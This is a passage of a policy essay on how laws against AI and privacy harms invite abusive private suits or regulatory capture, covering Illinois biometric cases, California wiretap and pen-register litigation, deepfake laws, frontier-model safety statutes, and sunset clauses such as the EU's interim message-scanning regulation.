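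Strike 3 is harder to condemn than Prenda because its suits do not repurpose copyright law. It makes films that people share without paying, which the law is supposed to stop. But the person who pays for an internet connection may not be the person who used it. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018) that being the account holder is not enough to make someone a plausible infringer, though a defendant has to hire a lawyer to benefit from the ruling. TorrentFreak's *Copyright troll files over 1000 piracy lawsuits in half a year* (2019) suggested that conditions were turning against such suits, but Strike 3's filings have risen every year since 2020.

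### Fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after the bankruptcy of a firm that let shoppers pay by fingerprint raised the question of who would get the prints. The Act requires private companies to obtain written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that they need not show any loss beyond the violation. This rule makes sense because nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint and the damage may not appear for years. Reuters counted nearly 2,000 suits under the Act between 2017 and early 2023, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023).

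Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle. From 2004 the company made staff scan their fingerprints to access computers and pay stubs, but it did not ask for her consent until 2018, according to Quimbee's *Cothron v. White Castle Systems, Inc*. She sued that year. The deciding question was whether White Castle broke the law once per worker or every time a worker scanned a fingerprint.

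In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, four votes to three, that each scan counts as a separate violation. White Castle estimated that a claim for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). At $5,000 a scan, about 360 scans per worker would reach that figure. Wilson Elser's *Illinois Supreme Court expands private entities exposure to liability damages* estimates that the company would have faced about $50 million if only the first scan had counted.

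The majority refused to reconsider in July. It said that awards are discretionary, so juries can keep them reasonable, and that the legislature should deal with any excess (Claims Journal, 2023). That did little to help White Castle, because a company deciding whether to settle has to consider what a jury might award.

In August 2024, the legislature changed the law so that a person whose fingerprint a company collects repeatedly in the same way can recover only once. For 9,500 workers, total recovery would be between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. Federal trial judges then disagreed about whether the change applied to suits already in progress.

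Counting people instead of scans, as the 2024 amendment does, does not cap the total. An Illinois jury had already awarded $228 million against the railway company BNSF by counting each of 45,600 truck drivers once, at $5,000 apiece, so the amendment would not have lowered that award. The judge later set it aside, and the parties settled for $75 million.

The suits also changed how companies behave. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its face-tagging feature, and in November 2021 it announced that it would stop recognising faces in photographs and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It also had other regulators to worry about, so the Illinois case was probably only part of the reason. The link is clearer for Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from photographs on the web. To settle a suit under the Act, it agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most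 private companies anywhere in the United States. Residents lost out in a smaller way, as some companies withheld harmless features from the state. In 2018 people in Illinois could not use the Google app that matched selfies with museum portraits.

### California's wiretap law and website chat tools

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967, when the worry was telephone tapping. The act lets victims recover $5,000 per violation without proving harm. Section 631 makes it an offence for an outsider to read a communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part.

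Many companies now have an outside vendor run an AI chat tool on their websites. A company cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation with a customer, but plaintiffs argue that the vendor can. *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026) describes two tests that judges apply. Some judges treat the vendor as an extension of the company, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the messages for itself. Others ask only whether the vendor *could* use them for itself. In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs got past the first stage because Google could use the calls it handled to improve its AI models, although Google said its contracts forbade this without the customer's permission.

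The same kind of claim can fail at a later stage. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over the chat tool on Converse's website because the plaintiff had no evidence that the vendor had read her messages in transit, as Fisher Phillips' *Federal appeals court hands out win in website chat wiretap case* explains. By that stage a defendant has paid for most of the litigation, so the capability test raises the cost of defence, and with it the price of a settlement, even in cases the plaintiff would eventually lose.

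It's debatable whether these suits repurpose the 1967 law. In its preamble, the legislature warned of new devices for eavesdropping on private communications, and a vendor that trains its model on what patients type into a clinic's chat box is much like a stranger listening in on a phone call.

The clearer case is section 638.51, which California added in 2015, mainly to tell police how to get court orders for "pen registers", devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. Plaintiffs now say that a website tracker is also a pen register if it passes on a visitor's internet address. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), federal judges in California have almost all accepted this and most state trial judges have not. The committee thought the federal judges had probably read the statute correctly, but still called the provision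 a "poster child for abusive lawsuits".

The industry group behind the reform bill told the committee that suits of all kinds under the Act had grown from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later. The group has a stake in the bill, but its figure seems to leave out many thousands of arbitrations, as Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* points out. According to the group, one Los Angeles lawyer pursued about 40 plumbing and heating firms around Sacramento for a single client, another lawyer who had only visited their websites. Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family installs solar panels, told CalMatters (2026) that she was "completely blindsided" by a suit for over $35,000.

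#### The reform and its limits

The first version of SB 690 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the Act's rules on wiretapping, recording and pen registers. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026) recounts that it passed the state Senate 35–0 in June 2025, then stalled in the Assembly. Plumbers and bakers were the public face of the bill, but Meta, Amazon and Google also backed it, and the broad text would have protected them in much more serious cases. A San Francisco jury found Meta liable under the Act for collecting details of users' menstrual cycles and sex lives from the Flo period-tracking app. CalMatters reports that damages could reach $8 billion and that Meta has appealed.

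SB 690's supporters thus had sympathetic victims, but the bill covered far more than those victims' cases, as is usual with AI harm bills. The Assembly committee noticed this and narrowed the bill to pen registers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. From January 2027, only the state's attorney general may bring pen-register claims against private parties over websites and apps. The law also ends private claims filed in the previous two years.

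Suits over chat tools can continue because they rest mainly on section 631. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to that section and to claims that cookie banners ignore users' choices. Newsom has asked the legislature to revisit the rest of the Act.

### SB 243 and the DEFIANCE Act

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets a person who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The injury requirement probably excludes a lawyer who opens a chatbot account only to look for violations, although courts may accept a small injury.

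The law does not specify how to count violations. A teenager who chats for six hours a day could go without two required break reminders daily, or 60 in a month. Damages could be $60,000 if each missed reminder is a violation, or $1,000 if together they count as one. For a class of 10,000 such teenagers, the total could be $600 million or $10 million. White Castle raised the same question, and California could settle it by adding a sentence on how to count violations.

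The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, but the House had not acted by early June. The version the Senate passed in 2024 set damages of up to $150,000, or $250,000 if the images were connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to TechYes' *Senate passes defiance act non consensual intimate ai deepfakes* (2026).

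Those sums are much larger than the $750 minimum for a film, and the accusation is more embarrassing than one of downloading pornography, so a wrongly accused man would have strong reasons to settle. But the right to sue belongs to the person in the image, so a troll cannot buy up victims' claims as Prenda bought films unless a later law makes the right transferable. The more likely problem is that many victims will never collect. The culprit may be a classmate or former boyfriend with no money, and few lawyers will take a case for a share of an award he cannot pay.

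### Letting candidates and officials act

Election deepfake laws raise a different problem, because the people best placed to use them are politicians in the middle of a campaign. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Governor Newsom said that such manipulation should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws:

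- AB 2839 banned materially deceptive media about candidates around elections and allowed private lawsuits, including by candidates and people who had received the material. Satirists could escape liability by labelling their work.
- AB 2655 made large platforms block or label such material. Candidates, elected officials, election officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

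Kohls sued at once, and in August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230's protection for platforms, and did not decide the free speech question. He found that AB 2839 "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025) and was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at HLLI.

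Minnesota's 2023 law has survived so far, mostly for procedural reasons. It makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes shortly before an election, and it lets prosecutors, the person depicted and injured candidates ask for an injunction. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law at the request of a state legislator, Mary Franson, because she had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). In December 2025 a judge in X's separate challenge said the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* has the docket). Neither ruling means the law is constitutional. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Montana sided with a political action committee accused of breaking that state's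 new deepfake election law.

A convincing fake released two days before an election can harm voters, and damages awarded a year later do not help them, so these laws offer fast court orders. But a candidate who gets a parody removed in the last week of the campaign benefits even if an appeal court later reverses the order. To avoid giving officials that power over criticism of themselves, a law could let only the person depicted sue, allow suits only over material presented as a genuine recording, and make a candidate who loses pay the speaker's costs.

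### Private suits or public enforcement

SB 690 replaced private plaintiffs with the attorney general, and many AI bills rely on an attorney general from the start. This stops the shakedown suits, but the law may then go unenforced. SB 690's own sponsor said that the attorney general had never used the Invasion of Privacy Act against online activity, and an Assembly report warned that the office lacks the staff to police every website in California.

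Texas has had a biometric law similar to Illinois's since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and none filed a suit until 2022. Meta later paid $1.4 billion to settle that suit. For more than a decade, Texans had roughly the same rights as people in Illinois, and nobody enforced them. But small Texas employers also did not face thousands of suits over time clocks.

A public enforcer also chooses whom to pursue. Most state attorneys general are elected and many go on to seek higher office, so they have reasons to pursue unpopular targets rather than generous donors. The FTC's enforcement of the Take It Down Act raises the same concern. A private right of action partly protects against this because victims can sue without the government's approval.

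California's Private Attorneys General Act combines private suits with public enforcement of labour law. A worker must notify the state before suing. The state can take over the case, and it keeps most of the penalties. This arrangement suits violations that affect thousands of people slightly, such as a chatbot's failure to give required reminders. It would serve the victim of a sexual deepfake poorly, because she needs the money herself.

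### The terms of a private suit

If a bill does allow private suits, five choices decide whether they become a business.

*Actual harm.* Requiring proof of financial loss would stop most abusive suits, but also most honest ones. The Assembly committee noted that the damage from a privacy violation often comes long afterwards, so requiring proof of harm undermines the remedy. It preferred to ask whether the conduct itself was a substantial intrusion. A bill can do that by limiting suits to people the company actually dealt with or depicted, and by listing the violations serious enough for a fixed award, which should always include intimate images.

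The bill should count repeated violations against one person as one, set a higher award for deliberate violations, and cap the total award. The federal Truth in Lending Act caps fixed awards in a class action at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. The percentage protects small firms, but $1 million is very little for a company like Meta, so an AI bill should keep only the percentage. Each victim in a very large class would still receive less.

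After a data breach, California's consumer privacy law gives a company 30 days to correct the problem before a person can claim fixed damages. Such a rule works for missing labels, reminders and consent forms. It also lets a company ignore the law until someone complains, so it should be available only once, and the company should have to delete whatever it collected unlawfully. The bill should not extend the rule to the publication of a sexual image, because that harm cannot be undone.

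*Fee rules* matter more than the award in small cases. The table assumes a $5,000 award and $15,000 in legal costs on each side. The weak claim has a 5% chance of success and the strong one 90%. In the last row, judges recognise half of the weak claims as frivolous and never mistake a strong claim for a frivolous one.

| Who pays the lawyers | Most a defendant would pay to settle a weak claim | Average gain to a victim who sues on a strong claim |
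|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | $15,250 | −$10,500 |
| A losing defendant pays both | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| Whoever loses pays both | $1,750 | $1,500 |
| A losing defendant pays both, a losing plaintiff only if the claim was frivolous | $8,875 | $3,000 |

Under the first rule, the victim does not sue and the innocent defendant still pays. The second, which SB 243 uses, helps the victim but slightly raises the price of a weak claim. Making every loser pay has the best result on these averages, but one victim in ten would owe $30,000, and many would not risk suing. The last rule is the best compromise if judges are willing to call a claim frivolous.

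*Penalties for abusive suits.* Courts punished Prenda, but the prison sentences came in 2019, years after its victims had paid. Filing fees and disclosure rules are cheaper and can work earlier. California charges people who file many disability-access suits an extra $1,000 per case and makes them disclose how many they have brought. An AI bill could do the same to anyone who files more than ten similar claims in a year. Since a few plaintiffs bring most of these suits, ordinary victims would rarely be affected, although a lawyer who represents many victims of one "nudify" site would need an exemption.

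The rules should also cover arbitration and demand letters. Sidley's *Consumer Class Actions Update* (2026) reports that most wiretap claims settle and that many of the demand letters appear to be AI-generated. Because most claims settle, a judge may never see the letters. A bill could require each letter to name the client, describe what happened to her and state how many similar letters the sender has sent that year. It could also let a recipient recover a fixed sum if any of this is false.

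## Working out who gains from the cost of compliance

Companies can profit from a law against AI harms without suing anyone. A firm may sell a product that the law requires others to buy, or it may easily afford paperwork that its smaller rivals cannot. The economists George Stigler and Bruce Yandle explained why legislatures pass such laws.

### Stigler and Yandle

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", an idea now called regulatory capture. He thought an industry would usually prefer barriers against new competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it.

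His main example was the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had one, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight, had influenced some of these limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. States had looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, which trucks threatened less. Limits were also looser where the roads were good, but that could equally reflect an ordinary concern for the highways.

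Stigler thought voters rarely stop such rules because each of them loses too little to bother finding out. Small, organised groups of customers do resist. Veterinarians, for instance, got licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers would have paid the higher fees. Stigler admitted that his licensing results were not robust. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), thinks the theory fits trucking and licensing but has more trouble with rules on health, safety and the environment. Most AI harm laws resemble this second group, which is a reason not to presume capture from the start.

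Yandle's theory was meant for rules with a moral purpose. In 1976 he began reviewing costly proposed regulations in Washington, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of the proposals. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they removed the legal competition for a day.

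Yandle also described a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. A single target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well at much lower cost. People who care about clean air have no reason to prefer the expensive method, so a drafter looking for bootleggers should study the method a bill prescribes more closely than its aim.

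### What would count as evidence

Lobbying records show who wanted a rule and how much they spent on it. Drafts, submissions and minutes show whether they influenced the wording. Both kinds of evidence may be available before the vote, but neither can distinguish a company that supports a rule only for profit from one that sincerely supports it and also profits. Smoke alarm makers, for example, lobby for rules requiring smoke alarms, which do save lives.

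Market shares and prices show whether anyone gained, but they take years to collect and many other things affect them. Higher sales prove little, because any mandate raises the sales of whatever it requires. Rising prices are more suspicious if the number of suppliers falls at the same time. Before a law passes, the most useful evidence is that lawmakers knew of a cheaper method that would have worked and rejected it.

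### Thorn and the detection mandate

Thorn, an American nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, sells Safer, software that checks images against known abuse material and uses a classifier to find new material. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for mandatory scanning would have given many more companies a reason to buy such software.

*The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance* (European Press Prize), a 2023 investigation by several European newsrooms, found that Thorn had paid the lobbying firm FGS Global more than €600,000 for 2022 alone. Fortune (2023) noted that the EU's lobby database listed Thorn as a charity. The Bundestag lobby register (2025) shows that FGS Global was still approaching German politicians on Thorn's behalf in October 2025. The subjects included data retention, which has no obvious link to sales of Thorn's product,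 Safer, suggesting that Thorn's interest in policy goes beyond selling it.

There is also good evidence that Thorn influenced the proposal. Days before its publication, Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, wrote to Thorn's director to thank the organisation for "evidence that has served as the basis to draft this proposal". Thorn later offered to help create the database for the planned EU Centre. The Centre would also approve scanning technology and supply it to smaller companies.

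When a journalist asked for the papers, the Commission withheld parts of them to protect the commercial interests of Thorn, a charity. It maintained that Thorn had not shared them to influence the proposal. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) called that claim "far removed from reality" and the refusal maladministration.

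According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Commission proposal on preventing and combating child sexual abuse* (2023), Thorn reported that its classifier finds 80% of abuse images when set to be wrong in 0.1% of cases. If that means 0.1% of innocent images, nearly all its alerts would be false wherever abuse images are rare, as calculated earlier. The Research Service added that independent experts would find the figures difficult to assess.

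Thorn rejects the accusation. Its policy director in Brussels told a committee of the European Parliament that Thorn's charter forbids it to operate for profit, that fees from platforms do not cover the cost of its programmes, and that it depends heavily on donations (Slifer, 2023). The Parliament's researchers also found that the Commission had consulted widely and followed the transparency rules. As a nonprofit, Thorn has no shareholders who could profit from the law, but it still has a reason to prefer a law that requires software because it earns part of its budget from selling it.

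Thorn thus had a commercial interest and influence, but nobody has shown that it gained, because the mandate never became law. Service providers would have had to pay for detection, and they are organised in the way Stigler thought would make resistance effective. Only 12.5% of the providers that answered the Commission's consultation supported a duty to detect known images, and 6% supported a duty to detect new ones. But privacy campaigners and the German government were more visible opponents, so the providers' opposition is weak support for Stigler's theory.

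### Age checks

The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for age-check companies, supports legal requirements for age checks. It argues that its members can confirm someone's age without revealing who they are, and it wants independent auditors to certify vendors against international standards. Certification would help to keep out careless firms like the contractor behind Discord's leak of identity documents, but it would also keep out cheap new firms.

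The association reported about five million extra age checks a day when the UK's rules on pornography sites took effect in July 2025. If that rate lasted and each check cost an assumed 10 pence, sites would pay about £180 million a year. Users are numerous and unorganised, so Stigler's theory gives more cause for concern here than for image scanning.

Large companies mostly argue about who should verify users' ages. Meta has campaigned for laws that require app stores to do it, which would move the job to Apple and Google, and both have resisted. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, wants age verification done on devices. Each proposal has respectable arguments behind it, but would also shift the cost from the company backing it to others.

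The British regulator, Ofcom, requires age checks to be accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and lists several kinds of method that can qualify. Because the rules don't favor one vendor, a site can switch if its vendor raises prices.

### Labels and watermarks

The main thing to check in a law on labelling AI output is whether it requires one particular standard. The EU's AI Act doesn't. It requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way that is effective, interoperable and robust as far as is technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden information about a file's origin and offer a free tool for detecting it, but lets them choose the technology. China, by contrast, issued a compulsory national standard for labels in 2025. Because the standard belongs to the state, it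 gives private companies little advantage, though it does give the government more control over the format.

A law with neutral wording can still favour one system in practice. C2PA, a specification for attaching signed records of origin to files, is the most likely to benefit. Adobe, Microsoft and others developed it, but anyone, including their rivals, may implement it without paying for a licence. However, a signature is useful only if other people's software trusts the signer, and whoever keeps the list of trusted signers could shut out a small publisher or a maker of free software. A law that required one company's watermark would be worse, since every competitor would depend on that company to detect it.

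### Do frontier safety rules protect large developers?

Critics make the same accusation about laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. They say large developers welcome safety rules because start-ups cannot afford them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in March 2026, are good tests of this claim. Both apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and both reserve their heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

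| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has any duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same |
| Who has the heavier duties | Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
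| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer below the revenue line must publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer above it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan and summarise its risk assessments. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities and a public research consortium.

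Estimates of developers' compliance costs are scarce, so suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company just above the revenue line and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The rules therefore favour the largest firms over the smallest ones they cover fully, but a start-up below the line escapes nearly all of that cost. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, paired the same computing threshold with training costs of more than $100 million, and a company that can raise that much will not be stopped by having to list the languages its model supports. That could change as computing gets cheaper and smaller firms cross the fixed threshold.

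The lobbying record is mixed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the developer Anthropic supported the bill, along with civil society groups, unions and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed it unless amended.

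Anthropic's support is consistent with capture, because the law mostly requires what the leading developers were already doing. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends New York's law, acknowledges this overlap in its findings. But California legislators responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which freed smaller firms, and by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes do not look like the work of companies building a barrier to entry.

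They also dropped compulsory independent audits. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had postponed the audits to 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Compulsory audits would have guaranteed that industry customers, but without them the public has to rely more on what developers report about themselves.

New York's bill changed in a similar way. Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendment replaced the bill's computing test with the revenue test and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

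New York's clause on the regulator's costs is more suspect than the thresholds. It requires large developers to pay those costs in "pro rata shares", but the bill does not define the basis for the shares. If the state divides the costs equally, a company with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as one with a hundred times that revenue. Setting the shares in proportion to revenue would fix this.

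The revenue threshold also weakens safety, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very dangerous model and have to publish only the short report.

### When the regulated companies allege capture

An accusation of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tool. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Two months later President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

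Opponents of state rules also prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It says it wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state races. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

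Company money therefore went to both sides, but on those early figures far more of it opposed state regulation. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its position fits the theory that safety rules hurt small firms. Brockman's position does not fit, because the president of one of the largest developers would have little reason to fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor if the act protected those developers.

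Europe shows a similar imbalance. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) describes a study by two groups critical of corporate lobbying, which found that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The industry's lobbying included a push to pause the AI Act. The 2025 total is about 250 times Thorn's €600,000, though the two are not directly comparable because the total covers every digital subject and Thorn's payments were for a single cause. Anyone who treats Thorn's payments as proof of a bad law should apply the same standard to the companies that would have had to buy its software.

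### Drafting so that nobody owns the remedy

A bill can set a required result and leave the method open, as with the plant-wide target that Yandle preferred. For image matching, it could set a minimum share of known images that a service must find and a maximum error rate, and have a public body test both. Testing costs money, and companies can argue for years about a vague result such as "reasonable" accuracy while victims wait. A short list of approved methods helps small firms that want certainty, provided that the law also accepts any other method that performs as well.

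Labels work only if everyone's software can read them, so they need a common format. The law should require that anyone can implement the format without paying, and that no single vendor can veto changes or decide whose signatures are valid. Because standards bodies are slow and large companies can afford to send the most people to their meetings, a regulator should be able to approve a second format.

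*Size thresholds* should depend on the kind of harm. Revenue is a fair basis for deciding which firms must write long reports, but a ban on fake sexual images should apply to firms of every size, because a "nudify" site with two employees can ruin lives. Duties that increase in steps are better than a single threshold at $500 million, though lawyers can dispute each added step.

Anyone who gives legislators evidence for or against a mandate should disclose what they sell, what share of their income depends on the outcome, and who funds them. This would cover Thorn, age-check vendors, record companies that want rights in voices, and trade groups that speak for platforms. Legislators should publish the submissions, and a claim of commercial confidentiality should not protect material that a government has used to justify a law. To spare small charities for victims the extra paperwork, the disclosure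 duty could apply only above a modest level of income or lobbying spending.

Publicly funded tools reduce both the vendor's profit and the small firm's costs. A state could offer free matching software or a free test for labels, as the EU Centre is meant to do for detection. But if officials buy one vendor's product for everyone, that vendor gains more than it would have from a mandate, so the contract needs open bidding and independent tests. Public tools also need a budget. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers some of the resources large developers have, but the group assigned to design it cannot start until the legislature appropriates the money.

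## Setting end dates and reviews

Drafters cannot foresee everyone who will later want to use a law, so some set a date for revisiting it. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it. A review duty only requires a report on how the law has worked, and the law continues whatever the report finds. Under the review duty in California's SB 53, the state's technology department must advise each year from 2027 on whether definitions such as the computing threshold need updating. The Take It Down Act has no end date or review duty.

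A sunset clause shifts the burden of winning votes from a law's critics to its supporters. To repeal an ordinary federal law, critics have to win over the House, the Senate and usually the president. When a law is about to expire, its supporters need the same approval to renew it, and either chamber can let it lapse by doing nothing. This matters most when a law protects victims who have wide public sympathy. Few legislators will propose repealing a law against child abuse images, but some will demand better safeguards before they vote to renew one.

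Sceptics reply that renewal becomes automatic, because by the end date agencies and companies depend on the law, officials warn of disaster if it lapses, and legislators fear the blame. Victims' advocates worry instead that a deadline can end protection by accident or because of an unrelated quarrel. In 2026 an EU scanning law and an American surveillance power lapsed within ten weeks of each other, testing both objections.

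### The EU's interim scanning law

In December 2020 a change in EU definitions brought webmail and messaging services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. Companies that had been scanning private messages for child abuse images could no longer do so lawfully. Regulation 2021/1232 gave them a temporary exemption until August 2024, by which time the EU expected to have a permanent law. No permanent law was in place by then, so legislators extended the exemption to April 3, 2026.

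In December 2025 the European Commission asked to extend the ePrivacy Directive derogation by two years. The governments in the Council backed this without changes, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). In their draft of the permanent law, they had already proposed deleting the end date, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Opinion 7/2026* (2026).

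On March 11 the Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and narrower extension. Talks with the governments failed five days later. On March 26 the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, and the exemption ended on April 3. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the vote a "serious setback for the protection of our children", according to Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*.

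The governments then revived the proposal, and EU procedure began to favour them. At a first reading, the Parliament can reject a proposal by a majority of those voting. At a second reading, it needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, to reject or amend the Council's text, and the text becomes law if the Parliament does nothing. The 311 votes that ended scanning in March would have been 50 short of the majority needed in July.

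Members of the European Parliament received 31 amendments to the Council's text. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the amendments they adopted on July 9 were all meant to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The governments accepted this exclusion two weeks later. The resulting Regulation 2026/1881 lasts until April 3, 2028, the date the Commission had originally requested.

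The table compares the terms in the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* with those in the final text, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| | Parliament's terms, March 2026 | The law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | August 3, 2027 | April 3, 2028 |
| Encrypted messages | Excluded | Excluded |
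| What providers may look for | Known images, and material that someone has flagged | Known images, new images and grooming |
| Whose messages | Users or groups whom a judicial authority reasonably suspects | Anyone on a service that scans |
| Traffic data, such as who wrote to whom | Excluded | Allowed where strictly necessary |

The Parliament won only one of its five demands, the one about encryption. That provision puts little burden on companies that scan on their own servers, but it rules out client-side scanning, which the leaked December draft of the permanent law might allow.

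The deadlines did even less to resolve the data protection supervisor's objections. He raised the same two faults in 2020, 2024 and 2026. The law does not specify which ground in EU data protection law permits the scanning, so providers rely on at least three different ones, and it has no effective safeguard against scanning everybody. He had suggested requiring providers to scan only a subset of messages, chosen by stated criteria. The July text still states that it provides no legal ground, and it sets no such criteria.

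This is a weak result for a safeguard that opponents of scanning value highly. Still, without an end date the Parliament would have had no vote in 2026, and there would probably be no encryption clause. The end date also affects talks on the permanent law. Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) warned in June that reviving the interim rules could derail them. Governments that can keep scanning going until 2028 have less reason to make concessions now.

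### Abuse reports during the gaps

Most of the evidence on what happens when scanning loses its legal protection comes from an earlier gap, between December 2020 and August 2021. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo said they would continue scanning. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted 58% fewer reports about the EU in the first 18 weeks of the gap.

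Child-protection groups say that abuse continued undetected and did not fall by anything like 58%. They say each missing report might have led the police to a child who was still being abused.

The 58% refers to reports, most of which came from one company, and many reports concern the same pictures. Facebook found that more than 90% of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was identical or very similar to material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of what it reported in those months. The police therefore lost a smaller share of their new leads than of their reports. But even a small loss of leads is serious if it includes new images, and repeated copies also matter to the people in them.

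There may never be a good figure for the gap of 2026, which lasted almost four months. The July law requires providers to publish the number of cases they find, their errors and the outcomes of users' complaints, but only for scanning under that law. Its transitional rules help companies that were using a scanning technology before it took effect, without requiring them to say whether they had stopped in April. Starting in 2027, member states must publish yearly totals of reports, children identified and offenders convicted, but these won't show the missing months separately.

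### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the procedures once a year but does not approve the individual targets, of whom there were 349,823 in 2025. The agencies also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. Critics regard these searches as domestic use of a foreign intelligence power.

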